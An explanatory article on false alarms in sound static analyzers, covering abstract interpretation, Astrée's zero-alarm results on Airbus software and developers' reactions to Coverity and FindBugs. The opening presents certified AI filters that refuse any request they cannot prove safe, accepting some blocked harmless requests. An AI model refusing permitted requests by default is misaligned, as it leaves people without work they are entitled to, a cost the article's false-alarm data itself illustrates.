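# False-alarm rates of sound static analyzers as a precedent for conservative AI safety checks

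## What is a sound static analyzer, and why does it raise false alarms?

A static analyzer is a program that examines another program's source code without running it. It works out facts about how the code can behave, such as which values a variable can hold or whether the code can read past the end of an array. Compilers use these facts to produce faster machine code, and programmers use them to find errors before the software goes into service.

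Testing, the more familiar way to look for errors, covers only the executions that somebody runs. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, make the standard point that testing may reveal errors but cannot show that none remain, whereas a static analysis with the right approximations can check every possible execution. To be sure of covering every execution, these approximations also include some behaviours that the program cannot produce. Sometimes the analysis reports an error that occurs only in those extra behaviours, and such a report is called a false alarm.

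A *sound* static analyzer reports every possible error of a given kind, but this guarantee comes with false alarms. Certified AI filters involve the same tradeoff. These are safety filters whose decision on a request comes with a proof, or a statistical bound, covering a stated set of inputs. A certified filter refuses any request it cannot prove safe, so it will refuse some harmless ones, and whoever deploys it has to decide how many are tolerable.

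### Misses and false alarms

An analyzer can miss a real error (a "false negative") or report an error that isn't there (a false alarm, or "false positive"). A sound analyzer never misses an error of the kind it covers, given its stated assumptions. A complete analyzer never raises a false alarm. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool that flags every line of every program is sound and a tool that never reports anything is complete.

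*Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) uses three sets to explain how soundness relates to false alarms. P is the set of states the program can actually reach, where a state is a point in the program together with the values of all its variables. S is the set of safe states, and A is the set of states the analyzer computes. The analyzer is sound if A contains all of P. If A lies inside S, then P does too, and the analyzer has proved the program free of the errors in question. If part of A falls outside S, the result is inconclusive. The program may have a real error, or the alarm may be false because the only unsafe states in A are ones the program can't reach. A sound analyzer can't miss an error of the kind it checks for, because any unsafe state in P is also in A.

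So an alarm from a sound analyzer is a failed attempt at a proof. Cousot (2007), in *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, describes false alarms this way and adds that people generally have to settle them by inspecting the code by hand, which is extremely costly.

A sound analyzer's guarantee covers only particular kinds of error, typically run-time errors such as division by zero, and not whether the program does what its users want. It also depends on assumptions. Astrée, a sound analyzer for C programs that a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in 2001, has to be given the size of an integer on the target machine, the behaviour of any missing library functions and, in some cases, the range of the inputs. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues point out in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that the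 result is sound only with respect to those choices. If an engineer specifies that a sensor delivers values from 0 to 10 and it delivers 11, the proof no longer covers what the program does next.

Some errors, such as writing through a stray pointer, can corrupt memory so badly that the rest of the run cannot be usefully predicted. After reporting such an error, Astrée analyzes only the executions in which it did not occur, so a later crash in a corrupted run may go unreported. Bertrane and colleagues therefore state the full guarantee for two cases, when Astrée raises no alarms or when someone shows by other means that none of the executions behind the alarms can occur. Someone who wrongly dismisses a true alarm may miss later errors as well as the one reported.

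### Why no analyzer can be both sound and complete

No checker for division by zero can always give an answer, catch every error and never raise a false alarm. Suppose we add a line that divides by zero to the end of any program Q that contains no division. The new program divides by zero if and only if Q finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any such Q finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs.

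Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none does. For any other property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

Every rigorous method of checking programs must therefore give something up, and Miné follows Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot in sorting the methods by what they give up. Deductive methods give up full automation, because a person guides the proof. Model checking gives up generality, because it works only on finite models or other restricted cases that an algorithm can settle. Sound static analysis is automatic and works on the full original source code, but it gives up completeness.

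Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but this is of little help in practice. A single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8,192 different states. Bertrane and colleagues likewise argue that the finite bounds on machine numbers do not help, because the number of combinations explodes.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about *all* programs, but it sets no minimum number of false alarms for the programs that people actually write. As Bertrane and colleagues note, a sound analyzer that always terminates will fail on infinitely many programs and succeed on infinitely many others. The designer tries to make it succeed on the programs that users care about. Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus flight-control software, which is a narrow class of programs.

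### Abstract interpretation, with a worked example

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. The method computes a set that contains every value a program could produce, but may also include values the program never produces. It applies the program's instructions to descriptions of sets of numbers instead of to the numbers themselves. A description might record only a variable's sign, or only its lowest and highest possible values. Each type of description is called an *abstract domain*.

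Take a program of four lines in which all numbers are integers:

```
x = a reading between 0 and 10
y = x
z = x - y
r = 100 / (z + 1)
```

In every real run z is 0, and the last line divides by 1. Nothing can go wrong.

Interval analysis keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable separately. After the first line, x lies in [0, 10], and after the second, y does too. For the subtraction, the analyzer uses the smallest x minus the largest y as the lower bound of z, and the largest x minus the smallest y as the upper bound. This gives [0 − 10, 10 − 0], or [−10, 10], so z + 1 lies in [−9, 11]. Because that range contains 0, the analyzer raises a false alarm about division by zero.

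Every step followed the rules of interval arithmetic, and every interval contains all the values its variable can actually take. But the analyzer lost information at the second line. After that line, the program can be in one of 11 states, with x and y both 0, both 1, and so on up to both 10. Two separate intervals cannot record that x and y are equal, so they allow all 121 combinations. Ten of the impossible combinations, from x = 0, y = 1 to x = 9, y = 10, make z equal to −1 and cause the alarm.

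If the analyzer raised no alarm in such a case, it would miss real errors in other programs. Consider a second program, identical except that y comes from another sensor that also delivers values between 0 and 10. Interval analysis computes the same ranges for it, but this program can crash, for example when x is 0 and y is 1. With only those ranges, the analyzer can't distinguish the two programs, so it must raise an alarm for both or for neither.

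An analyzer can avoid this false alarm by using a *relational* domain, which also records how variables depend on one another. The simplest one in Miné's tutorial records linear equations between variables, which is enough here. The second line gives x − y = 0 and the third gives z = x − y, so z = 0. The divisor is therefore 1, and the analyzer raises no alarm. In the two-sensor program, no equation links x and y, so the analyzer still correctly raises the alarm.

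Tracking more information takes more computation. For intervals, memory and time grow in proportion to the number of variables. Bertrane and colleagues compare this with *octagons*, a relational domain that bounds sums and differences of pairs of variables, for which memory grows with the square of the number of variables and time with the cube. With 10,000 variables, one operation takes on the order of a trillion steps, and the domain stores on the order of a hundred million bounds. The computation needed for polyhedra, which allow linear inequalities among any number of variables, grows exponentially.

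Losing relations between variables also makes the analysis of loops less precise. In one of Miné's examples, a loop runs while a counter I, which starts at 1, is at most 1,000. Each pass adds one to both I and a variable X, which starts at 0, so X never exceeds 1,000. Stepping through every pass of every loop would take too long, so the analyzer uses a shortcut called *widening*, which replaces a bound that keeps growing with infinity. The analyzer can then use the test on I to recover a finite bound for I, but no test mentions X, so X is left with no upper bound. A check that X is at most 1,000 therefore raises a false alarm, which the analyzer could avoid by tracking the relation I = X + 1.

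Some false alarms arise because an interval cannot exclude a value in its middle, a problem that has nothing to do with relations. Another of Miné's programs takes an x between −10 and 10, treats x = 0 as a special case, and otherwise divides x by its absolute value. The division is safe, but the intervals for x and the divisor still contain 0 after the test. One remedy is to work backwards from the supposed error. A divisor of 0 would require x to be 0, and no such x gets past the test. Here the backward pass is automatic and proves the alarm false. In harder cases it may only narrow down the circumstances a person has to examine.

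For any property to be proved, there is a coarsest description that is still precise enough to prove it, but Bertrane and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute that description in general, even for a single given program. People therefore have to design new domains when the existing ones are not precise enough.

### Sound analyzers and bug finders

Many static analysis tools do not try to be sound. École Normale Supérieure's project web page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, uses the term "static testing" for tools that consider only some of the possible errors, or pick out the most probable ones, to find the most frequent bugs. These tools are more commonly called bug finders, and Coverity and FindBugs are well-known examples.

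| | Sound analyzer | Bug finder |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | A report for every possible error of the kinds it covers, under stated assumptions | Reports of likely errors, with fewer false alarms |
| What it gives up | Completeness: some reports are false alarms | Soundness: real errors can pass unreported |
| What an empty report means | A proof that the program has no such errors | The tool found nothing, and errors may remain |

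Unsound bug finders also raise false alarms. The best-known accounts of developers ignoring their tools concern these bug finders, so those accounts are imperfect evidence about sound analyzers.

### Two ratios with one name

"False positive rate" can mean two different things. Suppose a program contains 10,000 operations, of which 10 are faulty, and a sound analyzer flags those 10 along with 40 safe ones. Of its 50 reports, 40 are false, so the *false-alarm share*, the fraction of reports that are false, is 80%. Writers on static analysis usually mean this figure. Writers on machine learning instead divide the number of false reports by the number of harmless cases, here the 9,990 safe operations, which gives 0.4%. For a filter, the corresponding figure is the *false-block rate*, the fraction of harmless inputs it blocks.

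Both numbers correctly describe the same tool. For the programmer who works through the reports, 80% of them are false alarms that waste time. A person who sends a harmless request to a filter with the same record has a 0.4% chance of having it blocked.

The two figures also respond differently when errors become rarer. If a fraction p of the operations is faulty, and a sound analyzer flags a fraction f of the safe ones, then

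false-alarm share = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

With p at 0.1% and f at 0.4%, the false-alarm share is 80%. If the programmers repair nine of the ten faults and change nothing else, the analyzer makes 41 reports, 40 of them false. The share rises to 98%, although the tool is no worse and the false-block rate is still 0.4%. In a program with no faults, a single alarm makes the share 100%. To bring the share down to 20% in the original program, the analyzer could raise only 2.5 false alarms on average among the 9,990 safe operations, a false-block rate of about 0.025%.

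According to the École Normale Supérieure team, general-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of the basic C operations in a program, and specialised ones on less than 10%. Since nearly all operations in a working program are safe, these percentages are close to false-block rates, and far higher than the 0.4% in the example. Even 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms on a program with 100,000 operations. Cousot says automatic proof fails in 5% to 15% of cases, and notes that 1% of 500,000 potential alarms is 5,000, too many to handle by hand. At an assumed ten minutes per alarm, they would take one person more than 800 hours. Astrée's developers gave these percentage ranges as rules of thumb, without naming the programs behind them, so they show little more than the order of magnitude.

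## How did Astrée reach zero false alarms on Airbus flight software?

In 2001 Airbus was planning the A380, a new airliner in which software would control more of the aircraft than before. The software would therefore be much larger and cost much more to test. Mauborgne, one of the analyzer's developers, recalls in the lecture slides *ASTRÉE* that Airbus expected nothing from bug finders, because critical software is produced under such restrictive rules that it contains very few bugs, if any. Airbus needed a proof that no run-time errors remained, but it could neither hire highly trained specialists to produce one nor investigate large numbers of false alarms.

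In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), the main technical paper on Astrée, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues judged that the general-purpose sound analyzers already on the market were not precise or efficient enough. Automatic proof typically fails in 5% to 15% of cases. These failures do little harm in a compiler, which deletes the run-time checks that the analysis proves unnecessary and keeps the rest. But they create a lot of work when the aim is a proof. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% false-alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines of code would require several person-years.

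According to *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010), companies given such lists often fixed only the errors that the tool reported as definite, and left the possible errors alone because there were too many to inspect. They were in effect using a sound analyzer as a bug finder, and they never obtained the proof.

*Astrée* (2007), by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, explains that they ran the tool to prove that no run-time error can ever occur, so every alarm needed an explanation. Their companion paper of the same year, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, calls zero false alarms mandatory. It points out that inspecting alarms by hand is costly and that the people doing it make mistakes.

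### Restricting the programs and the errors

Patrick Cousot proposed specialising an analyzer for one class of programs, which Rice's theorem does not rule out. Blanchet and colleagues note that for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision. Nobody knew whether people could find such domains in practice for an open-ended family of large industrial programs.

The team chose the family of synchronous control programs. An Airbus tool generates most of their C code from block diagrams that control engineers draw. Each program is mainly one large loop that reads the sensors, computes new values, sends commands to the actuators and waits for the next clock tick. Bertrane and colleagues give a tick of 10 milliseconds and a maximum run of 10 hours, or 3.6 million passes through the loop. The programs allocate no memory while running, never call functions recursively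 and make little use of pointers, so they lack several common sources of imprecision.

The programs were still hard to analyze. A typical program has about 10,000 global variables, half of them floating-point numbers, and the code generator scatters related computations across the whole file. The team could not ask Airbus to change the code and had no access to the diagrams, so it had to make all the adaptations inside the analyzer.

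The team also limited the analysis to run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large for its type. The rules of the C language already define most of these errors, so nobody had to write a formal specification, which Airbus did not have.

### From 1,200 alarms to 11

The first program Blanchet and colleagues analyzed from the family had been in service for 10 years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm on it was false. Most users of an analyzer can't presume this, and have to establish whether each alarm is false before they can look for its cause.

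The developers then worked in rounds. They ran the analyzer, picked some of the alarms, and traced each one backwards through the program by hand to find where the analysis had lost the information it needed. If the existing domains could express the missing fact but the analyzer had computed it too coarsely, they rewrote the operation that computed it or changed the widening. If no existing domain could express the fact, they designed a new one. A range that is too wide spreads to every later computation that uses it, so a single refinement typically removed dozens of alarms and sometimes hundreds.

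One of the earliest additions dealt with counters of external events. Interval analysis could find no upper limit for these counters, so it reported possible overflows. But the programs count each event at most once per clock tick, and the number of ticks in a flight is limited. The *clock domain* records how far each variable is from a hidden tick counter. With at most 3.6 million ticks, a counter that starts at 0 and rises by at most 1 per tick cannot exceed 3.6 million, far below the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion.

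Eliminating other alarms required tracking relations between variables. Octagons can express many of these relations, but a single octagon for all 10,000 variables would have required far too much computation. The developers had the analyzer form small groups of variables that occur together in the same block of code, and gave each group its own octagon. On the largest program, this produced 2,600 groups with an average of four variables. If every group had exactly four, one operation on all of them would take about 170,000 steps, compared with about a trillion for a single octagon. Only 400 of the groups improved the result, and dropping the others cut the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes. The analyzer can safely drop them because a missing octagon can cause a false alarm but never a missed error.

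Digital filters needed a domain of their own. A filter smooths a signal by combining each new input with its own two previous outputs. In simplified form, every pass through the main loop does this:

```
new_X = a*X - b*Y + t
Y = X
X = new_X
```

An example on the École Normale Supérieure project page uses the feedback coefficients a = 1.5 and b = 0.7. Suppose the input t lies between −1 and 1, and the analyzer tests whether X and Y both stay between −M and M. By interval arithmetic, the new X can reach 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which is always larger than M. No finite interval still holds after a pass through the loop, so the analyzer concludes that X can take any value and reports an overflow here and in the computations that use X.

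The real filter is stable, because the two feedback terms cannot both be at their worst on pass after pass. Blanchet and colleagues looked by hand for a quantity that captures this, and found

q = X² − aXY + bY².

With no input, one pass multiplies q by exactly b. This multiplies √q by √0.7, or about 0.84, and the input can add at most 1 to the result. If √q is at most 6.1 before the pass, it is at most 0.84 × 6.1 + 1 afterwards, which is still about 6.1. The points (X, Y) within this limit form an ellipse on which X never exceeds about 13.8. A filter that starts at zero therefore stays inside the ellipse. The argument works whenever b is between 0 and 1 and a² is less than 4b, and the finished domain also allows for floating-point rounding errors. The analyzer could then apply the domain to filters that nobody had inspected.

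The generated code also makes heavy use of Boolean variables. A person would write a test and act on it immediately, but the code generator stores the result in a Boolean B and consults B much later. If B records whether X is 0, and the program divides by X only when B is false, the division is safe, but an analyzer that treats B and X separately will raise a false alarm. The developers added decision trees, which keep a separate range of X for each value of B. The number of cases doubles with every Boolean in a tree. When the developers set no limit, some trees reached 36 Booleans, which allows 69 billion combinations. They found that a maximum of three Booleans, which allows eight combinations, was enough.

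Two changes concerned how the analyzer handles branches and loops. After a conditional statement, an analyzer normally merges the results of the two branches and loses any facts that were true on only one of them. Astrée can postpone the merge and follow the execution paths separately for a while. This *partitioning* takes a lot of computation, so the user selects the functions that need it. In loops, Astrée tries a series of increasingly large bounds before widening to infinity.

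Together, these refinements reduced the analyzer's false alarms on a 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, and to only 3 on some versions of the program. The earlier analyzer already had the clock domain, so a general-purpose tool would probably have produced more than 1,200. Blanchet and colleagues report that the program had more than 100,000 potentially faulty operations, so the alarms fell from roughly 1% of these operations to roughly 0.01%. If the program contained no errors, 100% of the alarms were false both before and after the refinements.

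### The results on aircraft and spacecraft

In November 2003, Astrée analyzed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, and raised no alarms. Its developers then extended it to handle the A380's software, which was more than five times as large and used parts of the C language that the A340 code had avoided. According to the École Normale Supérieure, Airbus began using the analyzer operationally at the end of 2004, a few months before the A380's maiden flight in April 2005.

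| Software | Lines of C | Running time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A340, primary flight control | 132,000 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0 |
| Airbus A380, flight control | 700,000 | 6 hours | 0 |
| Jules Verne, monitoring unit for docking (C version) | 14,000 | under 1 hour | 0 |

The A380 figures come from Mauborgne, and the Jules Verne figures come from Bertrane and colleagues. All of them helped build Astrée, so the table is the developers' own account.

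The Jules Verne was a European cargo spacecraft that docked automatically with the International Space Station. Its software was a control program of the same general type as the Airbus programs and far smaller, but Astrée's existing domains were not enough to analyze it. The software computes the craft's orientation with quaternions, which describe a rotation by four numbers, and the developers had to write a new domain for them. They analyzed a C version generated from a model, while the software that flew was written in Ada. Bertrane and colleagues consider the C version representative of the complexity of space software, but the result of zero false alarms applies only to that version.

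Building Astrée and specialising it for the first family of Airbus programs took three years, from 2001 to 2003, according to Bertrane and colleagues. Fitting it to the A380 family took about another year, since many of the domains carried over. Development took eight years from the first prototype to a commercial product, which AbsInt has sold and developed since 2009.

### How Airbus engineers removed the remaining alarms

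Unlike the developers' papers, the two Airbus papers show what Astrée's users could do with it. Both concern a control program of about 200,000 lines, with more than 10,000 global variables. Each complete analysis took about six hours, and the first one produced 467 alarms.

Delmas and Souyris describe how they traced an alarm. Astrée reports the exact operation, the chain of function calls that leads to it and the range of values that caused the alarm. It can also print the range it computed for every global variable. The engineers wrote these ranges next to the arrows on the block diagram and worked backwards from the alarm until they found where a range suddenly became much wider. They then extracted that code into a small program, where they could try remedies without waiting six hours for each result. When a remedy worked there, they applied it to the full analysis.

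One of these searches ended at a macro, a standard piece of code that occurs in many places in the program. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million, 200 times as wide. Further on, another copy of the macro enlarged the range again, up to the largest numbers the type can hold, and the overflow alarms began. None of the options available to the engineers made any difference, so they sent their small program to the Astrée team. The team discovered that the analyzer was widening too often for this code and delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. This reduced the number of alarms from 467 to 327.

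Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between the values in a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries:

```
C[i+1] - C[i]
```

In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor cannot be 0. Astrée tracked only the range of possible values of i, so it allowed for every combination of two entries, including an entry minus itself. This time the engineers could solve the problem themselves, by inserting a pair of directives that made Astrée analyze the function separately for each value of i and then merge the results. This removed the alarms in the function and many others further on, leaving 11.

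Two pieces of frequently used code accounted for 456 of the 467 alarms. The number of alarms can be much larger than the number of separate problems behind them, at least in software that a tool assembles from a small library of parts.

At least two of the last 11 alarms were real. In one, the program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25 and then divided by their sum. It read the registers again for the division, and their contents could have changed since the check, so the sum could be 0. In the other, described by Souyris and Delmas, a constant was too large for the signed integer in which the program stored it, and the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, and the engineers proposed a harmless way to rewrite the constant. Neither problem would have been easy to notice in a list of 467 alarms. Both papers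 report that the engineers eventually reached zero, which for these two alarms must have meant correcting the program rather than the analysis.

The effort is harder to judge, because neither paper gives the number of working hours. Souyris and Delmas say that users had to be software engineers who did not mind reading code, and had to know enough about the principles of abstract interpretation to understand why a range had become too wide. They found this within the reach of ordinary engineers. Both papers describe the person who reached zero false alarms as a non-expert user from industry, but this user could consult the tool's inventors and needed their help with 140 of the alarms.

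The same thing happened with another Airbus program, which converts data from one format to another and is at the edge of the family of programs the team built Astrée for. Astrée calculated that the program could read a table at any position up to 1,458, but no real execution went beyond 1,118. The engineers added directives that let Astrée derive the right relation between the variables, but the alarm remained until the developers improved how the interval and octagon domains exchange information.

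Delmas and Souyris drew a commercial conclusion from this. The customer has to reveal in detail how its programs work, and the supplier has to be ready to add new domains whenever the existing ones no longer suffice for a changed program. They called this a one-to-one relationship. Kästner and colleagues, several of whom work for AbsInt, are more optimistic and report that users rarely have to change their settings as a program evolves. Both can be true, since most changes to a program are small, but the Airbus papers are the better guide to what happens after a large change.

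### Programs outside the family

Results are much weaker for programs in which several processes run concurrently and share memory. One process can change a variable while another is using it, and events can occur in an enormous number of possible orders. The Astrée team built a prototype analyzer for such programs, Thésée, which was the forerunner of AstréeA. To keep the analysis manageable, Thésée records only the values that each process may write to a shared variable and discards most relations between shared variables.

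Bertrane and colleagues tried Thésée on an aircraft application with 15 processes and 1.6 million lines of code. The analysis took 50 hours and produced roughly 12,000 alarms. A reduced version with 5 processes and 100,000 lines produced about 100. The team had expected many alarms because they had not yet refined the domains as they had for control software. The alarm density gives this explanation some support, since it was about one per 130 lines and the A340 work had begun with one per 110. But the number of alarms may not fall as far this time, because shared memory is a new source of imprecision that the earlier refinements did not address.

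Automotive software raises a different difficulty. Some of its code comes from generators such as TargetLink, which deliberately let intermediate results overflow but still give the right final answer. In an example from Kästner and colleagues, a program adds two numbers between −1 and 1 in this way. Astrée correctly computes that the sum lies between −2 and 2, but raises three alarms because overflows occur along the way. More precision would not remove these alarms, because Astrée is designed to report overflows that the programmer does not consider errors. AbsInt added an option that suppresses such alarms, but the guarantee then no longer covers these overflows. In his slides of 2014–2015, Mauborgne still listed some of these alarms as unwanted and left open how best to change the definition of an error to exclude them.

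By then the commercial version had a domain for asynchronous code and supported certification under the main automotive safety standard, but Mauborgne gives no alarm counts for either use. In 2010, Bertrane and colleagues still described automotive and power-plant software as a future hope, once someone had built libraries of domains for them. The zeros in the table are all for synchronous control programs to which the developers had specifically adapted the tool.

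### What the zero depends on

Users can remove a false alarm by giving Astrée a hint about how to analyze the program, such as the directives for the interpolation function. A bad hint may waste time or leave an alarm in place, but it cannot hide an error, because Astrée still checks everything. Users can also remove a false alarm by stating an assumption about the world outside the program. Astrée does not check these assumptions, so a wrong one can hide a real error.

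The Airbus analysis needed many facts of this kind. The engineers supplied the range of every sensor input and the maximum number of clock ticks, and specified that sine and cosine return values between −1 and 1. They also rewrote some assembly-language functions in C and removed others, so the proof covers the replacements but not the original functions.

In an example from Kästner and colleagues, a program reads the position of a switch and stores it in a signed 8-bit variable. Astrée raises an alarm because nothing in the code limits which integer the switch can deliver. The switch has only eight positions, so the user declares that the value lies between 0 and 7, and the alarm disappears. If a later model of the switch sends the number 200 to indicate a fault, that number will not fit in the variable, but Astrée will raise no alarm as long as the old declaration stands.

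Astrée warns if it can prove that a stated fact is always false, and it lists all stated facts in its report for people to review. When the program's environment changes, somebody has to check the list again. Engineers can also avoid some of the risk by assuming less. Bertrane and colleagues suggest assuming that a sensor reading can be any value the hardware register can hold, since sensors fail and a well-designed program should cope with whatever they deliver. This may lead to more false alarms or require more protective code.

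Kästner and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded on its maiden flight in 1996, as the best-known example of what a run-time error can do. Part of its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the value could not become too large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster, and the conversion overflowed. A sound analyzer with no information about the velocity would have raised an alarm at that line, but not if the engineers had given it the range from Ariane 4 as a fact.

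## Why did developers ignore or switch off bug finders?

Airbus needed a proof, so its engineers had to explain every alarm that Astrée raised. Most software companies use analysis tools only to find some of their bugs. For them the checks are *advisory*, meaning that developers are free to ignore anything the tools report.

Developers' experience with unsound bug finders is only indirectly relevant to certified AI filters, which refuse a request instead of commenting on it. But it includes numerical data on how people react to false alarms, and several unrelated reasons why they ignore a tool.

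### Coverity's deliberately unsound tool

In 2002 academic researchers founded Coverity to sell a bug finder they had developed. By December 2009 about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code in total, had licensed it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) is an insider account of what these customers did with it.

The tool consisted of *checkers*, each of which looked for violations of one rule, for example that a program must release every lock it acquires. The aim was to find as many serious errors as possible with as few false reports as possible, not to verify that no errors remained. The tool could skip any code that caused many false alarms or made the analysis too complicated, whether a single assembly statement, a function or an entire file. A sound analyzer can't do this because it has to allow for everything that code might do, and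 it may raise an alarm as a result.

When Coverity had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it typically chose fewer false alarms, because customers saw every false alarm but normally couldn't see the errors the tool missed. Exceptions included potential customers who planted bugs in their own code to test the tool, and users who were upset when an upgrade stopped reporting a few hundred errors they already knew about.

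In a 2005 position paper for the Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools, Xie, Naik and colleagues described this choice as a trade-off among missed errors, computation and the user's time. They predicted that unsound tools would come into wide use first in almost every area. Sound tools would follow where soundness added little burden or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Flight-control software is an example of the second case.

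### The 30% mark and the loss of trust

According to Bessey and colleagues, when more than 30% of a tool's reports are false alarms, people can easily start to ignore the tool, and true bugs get lost among the false ones. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in checkers it considered stable. The article gives no measurements to support either number, so both are a vendor's rules of thumb, although Coverity had seen its tool used at hundreds of companies.

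The order of the reports also matters. If the first few are false, people tend to conclude that the tool is no good. The article's tentative guess for this number is three. Suppose that reports arrive in random order and that a customer gives up if the first three are all false. If 30% of reports are false, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of customers would give up, about 19 out of 700. At 20%, about 6 would give up, and at 50%, about 88.

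The actual risk is probably higher, because false alarms tend to come in groups. One piece of code that the analysis handles badly can cause many of them. At Airbus, two pieces of code caused 456 of the 467 alarms.

In sales trials, Coverity's tool had to give good results from the start. A Coverity engineer ran it on a customer's code, often millions of lines the engineer had never seen, and usually presented the results the same day. The engineer had no time to pick out the good reports and had to explain on the spot any report a developer asked about. A silly false alarm did extra damage because it could embarrass the customer's employee who had argued for buying the tool.

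Some of the reports that developers dismissed at these meetings were correct. One developer wrongly insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. Another defended code that used memory after releasing it, arguing that the program had not allocated any memory in between. Developers were seldom so plainly wrong, but Bessey and colleagues found that people who don't understand a report commonly call it false without investigating further.

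Distrust of a bug finder can start a vicious cycle. Developers who distrust the tool label its more complicated reports as false, including the correct ones. The tool then appears to be wrong more often, so they trust it less and dismiss the next complicated report more readily. Bessey and colleagues saw correct reports start this cycle as well as false ones. They had expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but the cycle convinced them that it could not.

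Coverity responded by dropping checkers whose reports were hard to explain. For many years it gave up on concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. These errors were not too difficult to find, but they were hard to explain to many users. Coverity instead used its more sophisticated analysis to suppress false alarms, since users don't need to understand why a report did not appear. Its tool therefore missed some real errors that users would have mistaken for false alarms.

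Even improvements to Coverity's tool could upset customers. At one company, version 2.4 had reported about 2,400 errors, and the developers had fixed about 1,200 of them when the company upgraded to version 3.6. The new version reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo his team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Some customers decided never to upgrade, and others upgraded only the checkers whose reports they mostly fixed. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

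### How false alarms accumulate

A tool can also seem worse to its users over time even if it hasn't changed. Chou (2005), a co-founder of Coverity, points out in the one-page paper *False Positives Over Time* that developers fix real defects but tend to leave the code behind a false alarm unchanged. The next scan therefore reports the same false alarms alongside fewer real defects.

Suppose a first scan produces 100 reports, 80 real and 20 false. This 20% false-alarm share is right at the limit of Coverity's target. The developers fix all 80 defects. Before each later scan, they write new code that adds 16 real defects and 4 false alarms, so the tool is just as accurate on the new code as on the old. They fix all the real defects after each scan.

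| Scan | Real defects | New false alarms | Old false alarms | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 60% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 64% |
| 11 | 16 | 4 | 56 | 79% |

By the second scan, the share of false alarms is already twice Coverity's 30% mark. Developers who fix everything they should are left with a list of mostly false alarms.

If the tool hid reports that somebody had already dismissed, each later scan would show only the 20 new reports, and the share would stay at 20%. Coverity put a lot of work into this, using a database where users recorded whether each report was true or false and reapplying those labels in later scans. But the code changes between scans, so the tool has to estimate whether a report is the same one as before. When the estimate is wrong, dismissed alarms come back, which Coverity's customers disliked very much. Storing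 the labels also makes the loss of trust more harmful, because a real defect wrongly labelled as false stays hidden in later scans.

Chou's paper in the workshop proceedings lists other remedies, each with a drawback. Developers can mark false alarms with comments in the source code, but customers were unwilling to do this until they had seen the tool find bugs efficiently. They can rewrite the code to remove the alarm, but customers were usually unwilling to do that either. The tool can list the most probable bugs first, but then users have to decide where to stop reading, and they are afraid of missing something. The simplest remedy is to switch off the checker or stop using the tool, but then developers miss the real bugs it would have found.

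Sound analyzers have the same problem, because Chou's argument applies whether or not a tool misses errors. The Airbus engineers avoided it by removing the cause of every alarm before the next analysis.

### Three attempts to use FindBugs at Google

FindBugs is a free bug finder for Java programs. William Pugh of the University of Maryland and David Hovemeyer created it to look for code patterns that are often mistakes. According to the FindBugs project, fewer than half of the tool's warnings are false in practice.

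*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts by a small team to make FindBugs part of everyday work at the company. In 2006 the team began running it every night on all of Google's Java code and put the results on a central web page. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page. Checking it was outside their usual routine, and they found it distracting to separate new issues from old ones.

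The team then reviewed the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, it held a review week in which hundreds of engineers looked at FindBugs warnings.

| | Warnings | Share of reviewed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,473 | – |
| Reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |

Finally, the team had FindBugs run automatically whenever an engineer submitted a change for code review, and posted the warnings as review comments. Engineers could suppress false positives and filter out low-confidence warnings. But the system sometimes presented old issues as new, and because engineers used different settings, they saw different warnings for the same code. Google ended this arrangement in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Sadowski and colleagues give two reasons for ending it, the inconsistent settings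 and a loss of confidence caused by what they call effective false positives.

An *effective false positive* is a report on which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the report was correct. A correct warning counts if the engineer doesn't understand it and does nothing, but a mistaken warning doesn't count if it leads the engineer to improve the code. Google later used this definition to set its limits on false alarms.

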